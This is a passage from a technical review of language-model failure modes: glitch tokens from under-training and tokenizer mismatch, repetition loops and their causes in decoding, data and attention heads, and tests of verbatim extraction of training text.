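Land and Bartolo then run a behavioral test on the 2% of tokens that look least trained. They put each token into repetitive prompts that would make the model very likely to produce it next if it were an ordinary token. If its probability stays below 1% in all of them, they count it as confirmed under-trained. The test uses the probabilities directly, so the choice of decoding method doesn't affect the result.

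Because the developers of OLMo v1.7 published its training data, Land and Bartolo could check their ranking against how often each token occurred in training. The ranking closely followed these counts, which ranged from zero to billions. Land and Bartolo also ran the behavioral test on all 49,575 eligible tokens. The test confirmed 191, over 90% of which were among the top 2% of candidates.

All the scanned models had under-trained tokens. The test usually confirmed 5–50% of the candidates, or 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The method tests at most 2% of the vocabulary, so it can't find more than that. For Qwen1.5 32B it confirmed 2,450 of 2,966 candidates, so that model probably has more under-trained tokens among those that weren't tested.

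Some of these models share a tokenizer or a training corpus, which creates a natural experiment. The research group EleutherAI trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the Pile. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer, while GPT-NeoX and Pythia share one that EleutherAI built from the Pile. OLMo's developers later reused the GPT-NeoX tokenizer with a different corpus.

| Model | Source of the tokenizer | Training corpus | Confirmed / tested |
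|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | The Pile | 200 / 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | The Pile | The Pile | 10 / 993 |
| Pythia 6.7B | The Pile | The Pile | 14 / 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | The Pile | A different corpus | 178 / 993 |

GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were trained on the same corpus with different tokenizers, while OLMo uses GPT-NeoX's tokenizer with a different corpus. GPT-J and OLMo, whose tokenizers don't match their training corpora, each have about eighteen to twenty times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-NeoX. GPT-NeoX is also larger than the other models, but Pythia is close to GPT-J in size and has almost as few confirmed tokens as GPT-NeoX. This is strong evidence that the mismatch causes most of the problem. The scan also confirms " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in GPT-2, the model for which OpenAI built the tokenizer.

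The pattern of failures can also show how closed models are related. Mistral's "medium" model, which the company offered only through its own service, could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This is consistent with a leaked early version of the model, which looked like a derivative of Llama 2 70B. These failures are weaker evidence of descent than the shared preference for "disperse" and "distribute", because two unrelated models with the same tokenizer could fail on the same strings but would be unlikely to give the same wrong answer.

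### Glitch tokens in recent models

Newer vocabularies have not eliminated the problem. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of glitch tokens in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI does not publish GPT-5's weights, but its open gpt-oss models use the same vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, so their embeddings can suggest which tokens to try. One such token is the Abkhaz word for "population". When asked to repeat it in September 2025, GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that means "people". The meanings are close, so the token had probably received enough training for the model to place it among words for groups of people, but not enough for the model to copy it.

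The gpt-oss embeddings also show that ranking tokens by vector length can miss tokens that a model handles badly. Some of the longest vectors belong to phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, and by Land and Bartolo's measure a long vector indicates plenty of training. Yet GPT-5 often failed to translate these phrases or name their language. Of about 50 such tokens, it succeeded in all four attempts on 18 and in none on 19. Claude 4 translated all of them correctly, so the phrases themselves are not hard to translate.

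*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) found clusters of objectionable vocabulary that stand out strongly in Qwen2.5-1.5B's matrix of output vectors. It infers that these strings were over-represented in training, whereas glitch tokens are under-represented. The GPT-5 results are a reason for caution about that inference, because tokens with large weights in that case often behaved like under-trained ones. However, the two cases involve different models and matrices, and neither developer has published the token counts that would show how often these tokens appeared in training.

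Tang and colleagues report far higher numbers than Land and Bartolo. They count 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or 17.17% of its vocabulary, and between 11.86% and 19.50% in ten recent models. Most of the gap comes from their definition, which counts a token as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat the string, spell it out or count its characters.

Spelling and counting are hard for reasons largely unrelated to rare tokens, since a token's embedding doesn't list its letters. If only failures at repetition are included, the Llama figure falls to 11,733 tokens, or 9.1%, still about twenty times the 0.4% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Land and Bartolo's threshold is much stricter. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%, greedy decoding produces the wrong one, so the token fails Tang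 and colleagues' test but easily passes Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues also include tokens that hold only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo leave out. The 0.1–1% range is therefore a better estimate of the share of severely under-trained tokens, while the 17% measures how often single tokens cause trouble of any kind. All ten models are post-trained, so neither the 17% nor the 9% is a rate for base models.

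### The same text as different tokens

Most strings can be split into tokens in several ways, but a model normally receives only the split that the tokenizer's merge rules produce. For instance, "Infrastructure" is a single token in Qwen3.8-27B, but shorter tokens can spell the same letters. This makes it possible to test whether a fault lies in the token or in the text. If a string fails as one token but works as several in the same model, the text can't be the cause.

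Tang and colleagues first tried deleting the merge rules that produce glitch tokens, so that the tokenizer would leave those strings in pieces. This repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B, but it broke other words. Without the rule that forms "rastructure", for example, the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, which then fail the test. In Llama, 9.73% of the previously normal tokens stopped working, and the total number of failures rose.

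Their final method ranks the possible splits of each glitch token, tries up to eight of them on a set of questions and keeps the best. A lookup table then substitutes that split whenever the glitch token appears in an input. The tokenizer is unchanged, and normal tokens are unaffected because the table doesn't contain them. The method repaired an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across the ten models, with a range of 80.50% to 91.04%. The questions used to choose the splits were worded differently from those in the final test, so the method can't have succeeded merely by fitting particular prompts.

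For the repaired strings, this is good evidence that the failure came from the token, but weaker evidence that under-training was the reason. Shorter pieces make letters easier to recover, so they would help with spelling and counting even if the original token were well trained. On repetition alone, which avoids this problem, the method still repaired 82.24%.

Whether a glitch token recovers depends heavily on how it is split. When Tang and colleagues always undid only the last merge, 38–44% of the glitch tokens in three models recovered. Splitting everything into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. Rare splits are themselves unusual inputs, since the model trained almost entirely on standard ones. Some tokens also fail by a narrow margin, and any small change to the prompt might rescue them. A missing control, rewording the question while keeping the glitch token, would show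 how many recover for that reason. The same dependence on splits can cause problems when a prompt ends in the middle of a token, which is a form of prompt sensitivity.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra write passages that contained glitch tokens, then computed the log loss on the 32 tokens after each one. When the substitute split replaced the glitch token, the loss on the same 32 tokens was 3.8% lower on average. A glitch token therefore makes the model somewhat worse at predicting the text that follows, even when no one asks it to repeat or spell anything. The effect is modest, probably because the surrounding words carry most of the information.

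### Where training gave no data

Low log loss doesn't prevent any of this. Let $P$ be the corpus distribution and $Q$ the model's, and let $c$ stand for a context, meaning everything before the next token. The part of the average loss that the model could still remove is

$$\sum_c P(c)\, D\big(P(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs in the corpus. If a token never occurs there, every context that contains it has weight zero, so the model's predictions in those contexts don't affect the loss. A model could therefore match the corpus perfectly and still produce insults after "StreamerBot".

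The softmax always yields probabilities, however, so the model still makes a prediction, using weights that training adjusted for other contexts. This is presumably why the replies to glitch tokens are mostly fluent, even when they are unrelated to the request, as "You're a jerk" was.

Watkins then studied inputs even further from the training data in *Mapping the semantic void*, posted as mwatkins (2023). He picked random points in GPT-J's embedding space where no token lies, inserted them into a prompt in place of a word, and asked for a typical definition. He took 100 points at each of 112 distances from the average embedding. At the average, the definition was a person who is not a member of a group. Group membership also dominated at very small and very large distances. Definitions at intermediate distances involved religious orders, royal families, holes, and small round objects of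 metal or stone. GPT-3 gave similar definitions for several glitch tokens.

Readers raised two main objections to *Mapping the semantic void*. The first was that the nested shells in its picture of the space need not reflect anything the model learned, because random points in thousands of dimensions nearly all lie at about the same distance from any reference point. The second was that the inputs are artificial, since no text can produce a vector that belongs to no token. The network also rescales vectors internally, so extreme lengths may have unpredictable effects.

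The follow-up, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, partly answers the second objection. It repeats the experiment on GPT-J and fifteen other base models and finds many of the same themes. Eight of the sixteen defined at least one random point, word for word, as a person outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also adds a prompt made only of ordinary tokens, which asks for a typical definition of an empty pair of quotation marks. Two Pythia models gave the same definition about Latter-day Saints, and GPT-4's base model answered with a person who is not a member of the clergy. The effect therefore doesn't require artificial vectors. The agreement between models is less remarkable because GPT-J and the seven Pythia models all trained on versions of the Pile.

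Decoding probably explains much of the odd detail. Most of these definitions came from greedy decoding or low temperatures. As one commenter pointed out, each word in such a definition is likely given the words before it, even if the whole phrase is rare. After "a person who is not a member of the", "Church" is a natural choice, and few churches have names that begin with that word. When the prompt contained the definition up to and including "Church", GPT-4's base model at temperature 0.5 named the Latter-day Saints in over 30% of samples and the Church of England in nearly all the rest. The commenter predicted that sampling at temperature 1 would give a much more representative set of definitions.

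The corpus may also contain definitions of an empty string. Text extraction sometimes loses a word, for instance when a page shows it as an image, and leaves only the definition. A model that has learned from such pages should respond to an empty pair of quotation marks by guessing a typical definition, and "A person who" is a common way for definitions to begin. On this reading, a glitch token in a dictionary prompt works much like a missing word, and the vague definition is a reasonable prediction from very little information. This does not explain the responses to requests for repetition, because no page in the corpus would lead from " SolidGoldMagikarp" to "distribute".

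## Decoding and training experiments: repetition loops

Glitch tokens put a model in contexts that its training never covered. A repetition loop has a similar effect without an unusual input. The model continues an ordinary prompt with ordinary text, then repeats a sentence, which builds up a context found in almost no document. Researchers have tested the decoder, the training text and parts of the network as possible causes by varying each of them.

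### Loop rates under different decoders

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, a base model, the openings of web pages it had not been trained on. The model wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a text as looping if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced loops in 73.66% of texts and plain sampling in 0.22%, compared with 0.28% for human text.

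The weights were the same in every run, so the decoding method alone changed the loop rate more than 300-fold. Smaller departures from plain sampling had smaller effects. The loop rate was 0.66% at temperature 0.9, and 8.86% with a top-k cutoff of 40 tokens and temperature 0.7.

Part of the reason would apply even to a perfect model. GPT-2's perplexity on the human text was 12.38, so a typical new sentence of 20 tokens has a probability of about 12.38⁻²⁰, or 10⁻²². People rarely repeat a whole sentence immediately. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu et al., 2022) reports a rate of 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but that is still about 10¹⁸ times the probability of a typical new sentence. The probability of saying something new is split among countless sentences, while an exact repeat is only one sentence. Greedy decoding compares single tokens, not whole sentences,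 so it doesn't always find the repeat. But if a new sentence starts with the same few words as the last one, greedy decoding can go on to repeat the rest.

Later studies cover newer models and longer texts:

- Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 sentences from the Pile to 50 characters and had Pythia base models continue them.
- Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, study compressed models, but also measured an uncompressed Llama model on Wikipedia openings.
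- Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, asked instruction-tuned models for structured output such as tables, logs and JSON records, and counted loops that ran to the length limit.

| Study and model | Maximum length in tokens | Greedy | Truncated sampling | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-2 Large | 200 | 73.66% | 0.36% (top-p 0.95) | 0.22% |
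| Lee and colleagues, Llama | 200 | 26.6% | 5.9% (top-p 0.9) | not tested |
| Mahaut and Franzon, Pythia | 300 | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Chen and Wang, Qwen3 4B | 3,000 | not tested | 16.4% (developer's settings) | 6.7% |
| Chen and Wang, Llama 3.1 8B | 3,000 | not tested | 15.0% (developer's settings) | 0% |

The studies define loops differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The developers' settings in Chen and Wang's rows also include a temperature of 0.6. Kwon and Zou's figure of 6.8%, from samples of up to 4,096 tokens with a top-p cutoff, is in the same range as these results.

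Truncated sampling looks harmless in the short GPT-2 texts, but with the developers' settings, 15–16% of Chen and Wang's structured outputs looped until they reached 3,000 tokens. Length explains some of the difference, since if a loop began in 0.22% of 200-token stretches and never ended, about 3% of 3,000-token texts would end in a loop. Plain sampling removed the loops in Chen and Wang's outputs from Llama 3.1 8B but not from Qwen3 4B.

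Generated text also gets worse in general as it gets longer. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Minh and colleagues (2026) disabled the end-of-text token, so instruction-tuned models had to keep writing for 16,000 tokens. At temperature 1, quality ratings from another model fell from about 5 out of 10 at the beginning to about 2.5 at the end, and the choice of truncation method hardly mattered. But the ratings don't measure repetition loops, and many of the models had probably reached a natural stopping point long before the end.

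How often loops occur also depends on the type of text. With the developers' settings, Chen and Wang found loops of any length in 21% of Qwen3 4B's structured outputs but in none of its prose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 16% and 7%. Human tables and logs also contain a lot of repetition, so repetition is a more reasonable prediction there.

### Why each repeat makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues noticed that most phrases they tried, including random ones, became more probable each time they occurred. Xu and colleagues measured this effect, which they call self-reinforcement. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikitext-103 and gave it sentences, each repeated 100 times. A thousand sentences came from Wikipedia, a thousand from books, and a thousand were random strings of tokens. In the second copy of a sentence, over 90% of the tokens were already more probable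 than in the first. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off.

A sentence's probability rose faster if it was higher to begin with. This makes greedy decoding especially prone to loops, because it produces probable sentences and then keeps choosing the most likely continuation.

Self-reinforcement can be reasonable prediction. After "I love oranges. I love", a human reader would also expect "oranges" more than after "I love" alone. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is mechanical, with each sentence repeating the previous one 99% of the time, and that on all other pages a sentence repeats 0.02% of the time. After one sentence, an ideal predictor gives an immediate repeat a probability of 0.03%. If the repeat happens, the page is about 33% likely to be mechanical, so a second repeat is also about 33% likely. After two repeats, a third is 99% likely.

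An accurate model of a corpus with a few mechanical pages should therefore show a steep rise. Finding an error in the learned distribution would require comparing the model's curve with how often pages in its corpus repeat a sentence again after already repeating it two or three times.

Ordinary training text contains few such pages, so it only weakly constrains what the model does after several repeats. Xu and colleagues showed this by training their model further on artificially repeated sentences, penalizing it when the probability rose from one copy to the next. The model then repeated itself less, and its perplexity on real text did not get worse. As with glitch tokens, a low log loss is weak evidence of how a model behaves in contexts that hardly occur in the corpus.

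### How long a loop lasts

Once a loop has started, the context at every step is known in advance. If the sentence has $L$ tokens and the decoder picks the $l$-th one with probability $q_l$, the probability of another complete copy is

$$Q=\prod_{l=1}^{L} q_l$$

If $Q$ stays constant, the loop survives $m$ more copies with probability $Q^m$, and the expected number of further copies is $Q/(1-Q)$.

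If a model in a loop gives each token of a ten-token sentence a probability of 0.99, the sentence repeats with a probability of 0.90, and the loop lasts about 10 cycles under plain sampling. At 0.999 per token, these figures rise to 0.99 and about 100 cycles. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence forever in both cases, because the next token of the loop is always the most likely one. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 does the same, because the loop's token alone reaches the threshold and the decoder discards all others. Chen and Wang call this a lock.

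They measured how often locking occurs by feeding eleven instruction-tuned models text repeated up to 200 times and calculating what each decoder would do. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages had locked by the end, depending on the model. None had locked under plain sampling, because every token keeps some probability. Locking requires the repeated token to have a high probability at every position in the sentence. The number of repetitions needed for half of the sentences to reach that point ranged from 5 to 71 across models.

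After 200 repetitions, the natural log-odds of the loop's next token were about 6 for a typical token in Llama 3.2 3B and about 18 in Gemma 2 9B. If every token in a ten-token sentence had those odds, plain sampling would continue the loop for about 40 cycles in Llama and more than six million in Gemma. Real loops should usually end sooner because they tend to break at their least certain token.

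A loop can reach the token limit even if each repetition isn't certain to lead to another. At temperature 0.6 with no sampling cutoff, 53 of Qwen3 4B's 360 structured outputs looped to the 3,000-token limit, compared with 59 under the developer's settings. A ten-token sentence must appear 300 times to fill 3,000 tokens, and if each copy follows with a probability of 0.999, the loop reaches the limit 74% of the time.

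Many loops can be prevented by choosing different but still likely tokens where they start. Lee and colleagues found the point where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's two most likely choices, and let the model continue. The rate of repetitive texts fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling.

Decoders can also penalize repetition directly, but repeating earlier text is often correct, and these penalties don't distinguish correct repetition from loops. Chen and Wang tested DRY, a widely used penalty that grows with the length of the repeated passage. It lowered accuracy on two sets of math problems by 2.5 to 14.2 points, since derivations reuse the same expressions. When users asked for exact repetition, the success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

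### Repetition in the training text

One explanation is that models repeat because their training text does. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measure repetition as the share of word pairs in a text that have already appeared in it. For example, "the cat sat the cat ran" scores 20% because one of its five pairs is a repeat. They sorted the text within each of five datasets by this measure, divided each dataset into six parts of equal length and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. The output was over ten times as repetitive as the training data.

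Sorting text this way may also change its subject and format, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on complete datasets. During training, they randomly blocked the model's attention (the mechanism through which it draws on earlier tokens) to phrases that occurred more than once. As a control, they blocked attention to the same number of random tokens. The table shows the share of repeated pairs under greedy decoding.

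| Training text | Human text | Ordinary training | Random tokens blocked | Repeated phrases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext-103 | 3.56% | 47.05% | 38.33% | 9.78% |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 2.77% | 51.74% | 38.82% | 10.15% |
| OpenWebText2 | 4.53% | 73.96% | 63.43% | 25.24% |

Blocking repeated phrases reduced repetition far more than blocking random tokens. It also made the model worse at predicting real text, with perplexity on Wikitext-103 rising from 21.98 to 28.26, an increase of 0.25 nats per token. So learning from repetition helps a model predict text, which is what it is trained to do.

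The experiment supports the data explanation less directly than it seems to. It left the repeated phrases in the training text and changed only the model's ability to look back at them, and therefore its opportunity to learn copying. The results fit equally well with the view that a copying mechanism inside the network causes loops.

The tenfold amplification also depends on greedy decoding, which all these tests used. Holtzman and colleagues found that short texts generated by plain sampling did not loop more than human writing does.

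Fine-tuning has a similar effect. In Llama 2 7B's output, 47.79% of pairs were repeated before fine-tuning and 15.08% after training on Alpaca, an instruction dataset with little repetition. Training the model instead on instruction data that Li and colleagues built from Wikitext-103 raised the figure to 54.10%. Post-training may therefore reduce loops partly because of the kind of text it uses.

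### Copying circuits

Researchers who look inside the network for the cause of repetition loops usually point to induction heads. An attention head is a unit that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If an article has introduced "Sarah Okonkwo", an induction head helps predict the surname when "Sarah" appears again. In a loop, it finds the previous copy of the sentence and predicts its next word.

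Copying of this kind is useful in normal text. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of repeated words from GPT-2, the predicted probability dropped noticeably for words tied to the subject of the text but hardly changed for grammatical words and fixed expressions.

The data and network explanations are compatible. Vera Zúñiga's *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the training data determines whether induction heads form, and that too much repeated data can damage them.

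Induction heads may not fully explain repetition loops. Mahaut and Franzon compared two ways of getting Pythia to produce the same loop. In the natural condition, the loop followed a human-written opening, and in the induced condition, the prompt was two copies of the repeated passage. The outputs were identical, but the model's confidence was high from the start in the natural loops and initially low in the induced ones.

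The attention heads also differed between natural and induced loops. In Pythia 1.4B, two heads contributed to both kinds, but in natural loops they peaked only at the second cycle, when there was something to copy. Another head promoted only the natural loops, and many more made small contributions. In induced loops, some heads counteracted repetition, more strongly with each cycle. These differences suggest that copying takes over a natural loop after something else has started it. The evidence is partly correlational because it comes from reading out what each head promotes, not from switching heads off.

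In an experiment on longer texts, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, observed that some attention heads fix on the most recent stretch of repeated text during a loop. Their program detects this state and deletes the repeated stretch from the model's working memory, while keeping the beginning of the prompt and a sample of the rest. On prompts designed to cause loops, this lowered the loop rate by more than 90 percentage points. The repeated text in the context therefore keeps the loop going. The result doesn't show which heads are responsible, because deleting text removes it for all of them.

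### Failing to repeat a single word

Models can also stop repeating when they should continue. When asked to repeat one word many times, several models do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text, sometimes a passage from their training data. A person might get bored or lose count, but would be very unlikely to start reciting an unrelated text.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced this to how a network recognizes the start of a text. Many models give the first token an unusually large share of attention. This effect, called an attention sink, seems to help them write fluently. In Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token. The mark causes a few neurons in a later layer to make that token's internal values very large, which draws attention to the token in the following layers.

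The first layer recognizes the first token because it has nothing else to attend to. An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it can see:

$$o=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j,\qquad \sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

For the first token, this average is just the token's own vector. If the text is a long run of the same word, all the vectors $v_j$ in the run are equal, so their average is also that vector, whatever the weights. Information about position affects only the weights, so it doesn't change the average. Any words before the run still contribute, but less as the run gets longer. With ten introductory tokens, 500 repetitions and equal weights, they make up only about 2% of the average. Yona and colleagues proved that the network's internal state for the last repeated token approaches its state for that token on its own.

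The network then treats the repeated words as if each were the start of a text. To check this, Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons that enlarge the first token's values, and the abnormal values on the repeated words shrank too. They found similar mechanisms in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, and developed a correction that largely prevents the failure without harming performance on other tasks.

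This is the clearest case of a behavior caused by the network itself. The abnormal internal values arise while the model processes the input, before a decoder chooses a token, and a targeted change to the network corrects the behavior. The corpus contributes only in that very few documents repeat one word hundreds of times. The proof covers single repeated tokens. A looping sentence contains different tokens with different vectors, which may be why a model can repeat a sentence for far longer than it can repeat one word.

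### Different models from the same corpus

If the corpus determined how a model repeats, models trained on the same corpus should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga tested this on 17 pretrained models. Each run starts from two random tokens, appends the model's most likely next token, drops the oldest token and continues from the remaining two. Each model got 96 runs. The main measure is how many runs end with the model predicting the same token over and over.

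Pythia and GPT-Neo both trained on the Pile.

| Model | Share of starts ending in a self-repeating token | Share ending at the most common end token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.05 | 0.46 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

In six of the seven models, the most common end token was the line break. The larger GPT-Neo models reached it more often than most of the Pythia models, but then moved on to other tokens, while Pythia kept producing line breaks. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the corpus determines which token the runs reach, and that something about the network determines whether they stay on it.

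A version of Pythia 410M trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed gave almost the same result as the standard version, 0.43 against 0.46. This is weaker evidence against the data explanation than it appears, because the model went through the smaller corpus about one and a half times and so saw much of the text twice.

The census is observational, and the two families differ in more than their architecture. Their tokenizers, training schedules and data order may also differ. The test generates no text, and a memory of two tokens is far too short for a sentence loop. When Vera Zúñiga extended the window to 16 tokens, the share of self-repeating endings fell to zero in four of six models. Real files also contain series of line breaks. The census does show that models trained on the same corpus can differ considerably in their tendency to repeat a token, but whether that difference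 extends to looping in full texts is unknown.

### Model size and missing knowledge

Larger models generally loop less, but they sometimes invent answers instead. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked models for more facts than exist. One prompt starts a numbered list of 25 colors of the Olympic rings, although there are only five. Under greedy decoding, small Pythia models tended to repeat earlier answers, while larger ones gave more correct answers and more invented ones.

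Longer training had a similar effect. Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens, but later in training it repeated itself less and made up more answers. Even large models began repeating themselves late in a list, after they had run out of correct answers and then of plausible made-up ones. Ivgi and colleagues therefore describe repetition as the simplest fallback when a model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

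The gains from size also diminish. Li and colleagues tested Meta's OPT models under greedy decoding and found that repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters but only slowly beyond that. The largest model they tested, with 66 billion parameters, was still very repetitive.

### Why loops returned in reasoning models

Instruction-tuned chat models loop relatively little, but the problem returned with reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open reasoning models on problems from a US high-school math competition, with 20 attempts per problem at each temperature. An attempt counted as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its attempts and a 32-billion-parameter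 Qwen model in 37%.

The student model OpenThinker3-1.5B learned from solutions written by its teacher, QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its attempts and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop as often as the teacher under any decoder, so the difference must come from errors in what the student learned. The student also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of attempts on the hardest and 13% on the easiest.

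Pipis and colleagues explain how such errors can favor repetition. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the correct next step with probability $1-p$ and restates something with probability $p$. The student can't tell which of $n$ possible steps is correct. The best it can do to lower its log loss is to divide the probability among them:

$$P(\text{restate})=p,\qquad P(\text{each possible step})=\frac{1-p}{n}$$

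With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the student gives restating a probability of 0.30 and each possible step 0.14. Moving on has a total probability of 0.70, but greedy decoding always restates, whereas the teacher can identify the correct step and would take it. The same choice then recurs for the student with one more repetition in its context.

Small networks trained on a path-finding puzzle kept returning to the start at low temperature when the correct path was hard to learn. Their training examples moved forward with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3, so a perfect learner under greedy decoding would never go back.

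Loops also arose when nothing was hard to learn. If several next steps are equally good, a network may come to favor one slightly by chance. The network tends to favor the same step when a similar decision comes up later, and greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice. A similar pattern appeared in one real solution, where the student made an error, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same error again, several times.

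Both mechanisms can easily arise in reasoning, because good solutions often restate facts and go back to check earlier steps. Raising the temperature largely eliminated the loops by adding randomness, but it didn't teach the students which step to take next, and their solutions remained longer than the teacher's.

These are post-trained models, but training on a teacher's text uses the same objective as pretraining. A base model that hasn't learned the next fact in a biography also has to spread its probability over many candidates, while copying the previous sentence gives it one definite continuation. This would explain why Ivgi and colleagues' small base models repeated themselves where larger ones wrote something else.

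### The share of decoder, corpus and learned distribution

In short texts from base models, the decoding method causes most repetition loops. GPT-2 Large looped in almost three quarters of its texts under greedy decoding, but about as rarely as people do under plain sampling. Greedy loops shouldn't be presented as typical of what a base model has learned, because greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, even when others are almost as likely.

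However, the low rate under plain sampling is only weak evidence that GPT-2 handles repetition correctly. Its plain samples drift toward incoherence instead, with a perplexity of 22.73 compared with 12.38 for human text. An implausible token can interrupt a loop before it becomes established, so the incoherence may partly offset a tendency to repeat.

When models share a decoder and training text but loop at different rates, the difference clearly comes from errors in the learned distribution. This is true of Pythia models of different sizes, and of OpenThinker3 when compared with its teacher. Greedy decoding makes these errors visible, but it can't produce different loop rates from identical distributions.

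Models can loop even without low-quality pages in their training corpus. The Wikitext-103 models looped heavily under greedy decoding, although their training text almost never repeats a sentence immediately. The corpus contributes mainly through the names, technical terms and other repetition found in good writing, which make copying earlier text useful for prediction. Mechanically repetitive pages may also contribute to looping in models trained on the web, especially in tables and logs.

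It is still unclear whether base models produce abnormal repetition loops in long text under plain sampling. Chen and Wang found a 6.7% loop rate for Qwen3 4B that truncation and low temperature can't explain, but the model was post-trained and was writing tables and records, and Llama 3.1 8B had no such loops under the same conditions. Researchers could settle the question by taking plain samples of several thousand tokens from a base model with a public training corpus, such as Pythia, and comparing them with corpus documents of the same type and length. They would need to measure how often a text starts repeating and, separately, how often it stops.

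## Extraction tests: verbatim regurgitation

A model regurgitates when it reproduces text from its training corpus that the prompt does not contain. This differs from a repetition loop, in which the model copies text already in its context. Researchers test for regurgitation by giving a model the opening of a passage it trained on and checking whether it continues with the words that follow in the original.

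### Three ways to score a recitation

A greedy extraction test counts a passage as extracted if the model, given the opening, reproduces the rest exactly under greedy decoding. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of a corpus that contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and a model that supplies the number after the first four words. The usual test uses an opening of at least 50 tokens and a continuation of 50 tokens (about 25 words).

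Probabilistic extraction measures how likely a model is to produce the original continuation when sampled. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the continuation's 50 tokens. A single run of the network over the original passage gives all 50, so no sampling is needed. At 0.99 per token, the continuation has a probability of 0.61, or about three in five. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 0.005, or about one in 200. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if this probability is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token.

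The two scores can differ in either direction. If the correct token is always the most likely one, with a probability of 0.6, greedy decoding reproduces the entire passage, but sampling would do so only about once in 120 billion attempts. Conversely, Llama 1 13B has a 14.3% chance of reproducing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly by sampling, but greedy decoding produces a slightly different version.

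That example comes from Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. The probability of near-verbatim extraction is the total probability of all continuations that differ from the original by at most a few tokens, typically five insertions, deletions or substitutions. For the *Gatsby* passage, the total is at least 71.6%. There are too many variants to check, so the method adds up only those it finds by beam search, which keeps a small number of the most likely partial continuations at each step. The results are therefore lower bounds.

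The probabilities in these book studies are for top-k sampling with $k=40$. The cutoff makes most passages slightly more likely than they are under the learned distribution, but a passage has zero probability if any of its tokens ranks below the top 40.

### Model size, duplication and prompt length

In early tests of the GPT-Neo models, which were trained on the Pile, Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points. Passages were also easier to extract when the corpus contained more copies of them or when the model was given a longer opening. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

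These percentages don't apply to the corpus as a whole, because the researchers deliberately included many highly duplicated passages. They estimate that GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model, memorized at least 1% of the full Pile.

A model can complete some passages without having seen them in training. As a baseline, Carlini and colleagues gave the same openings to GPT-2, which was trained on different web text. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases.

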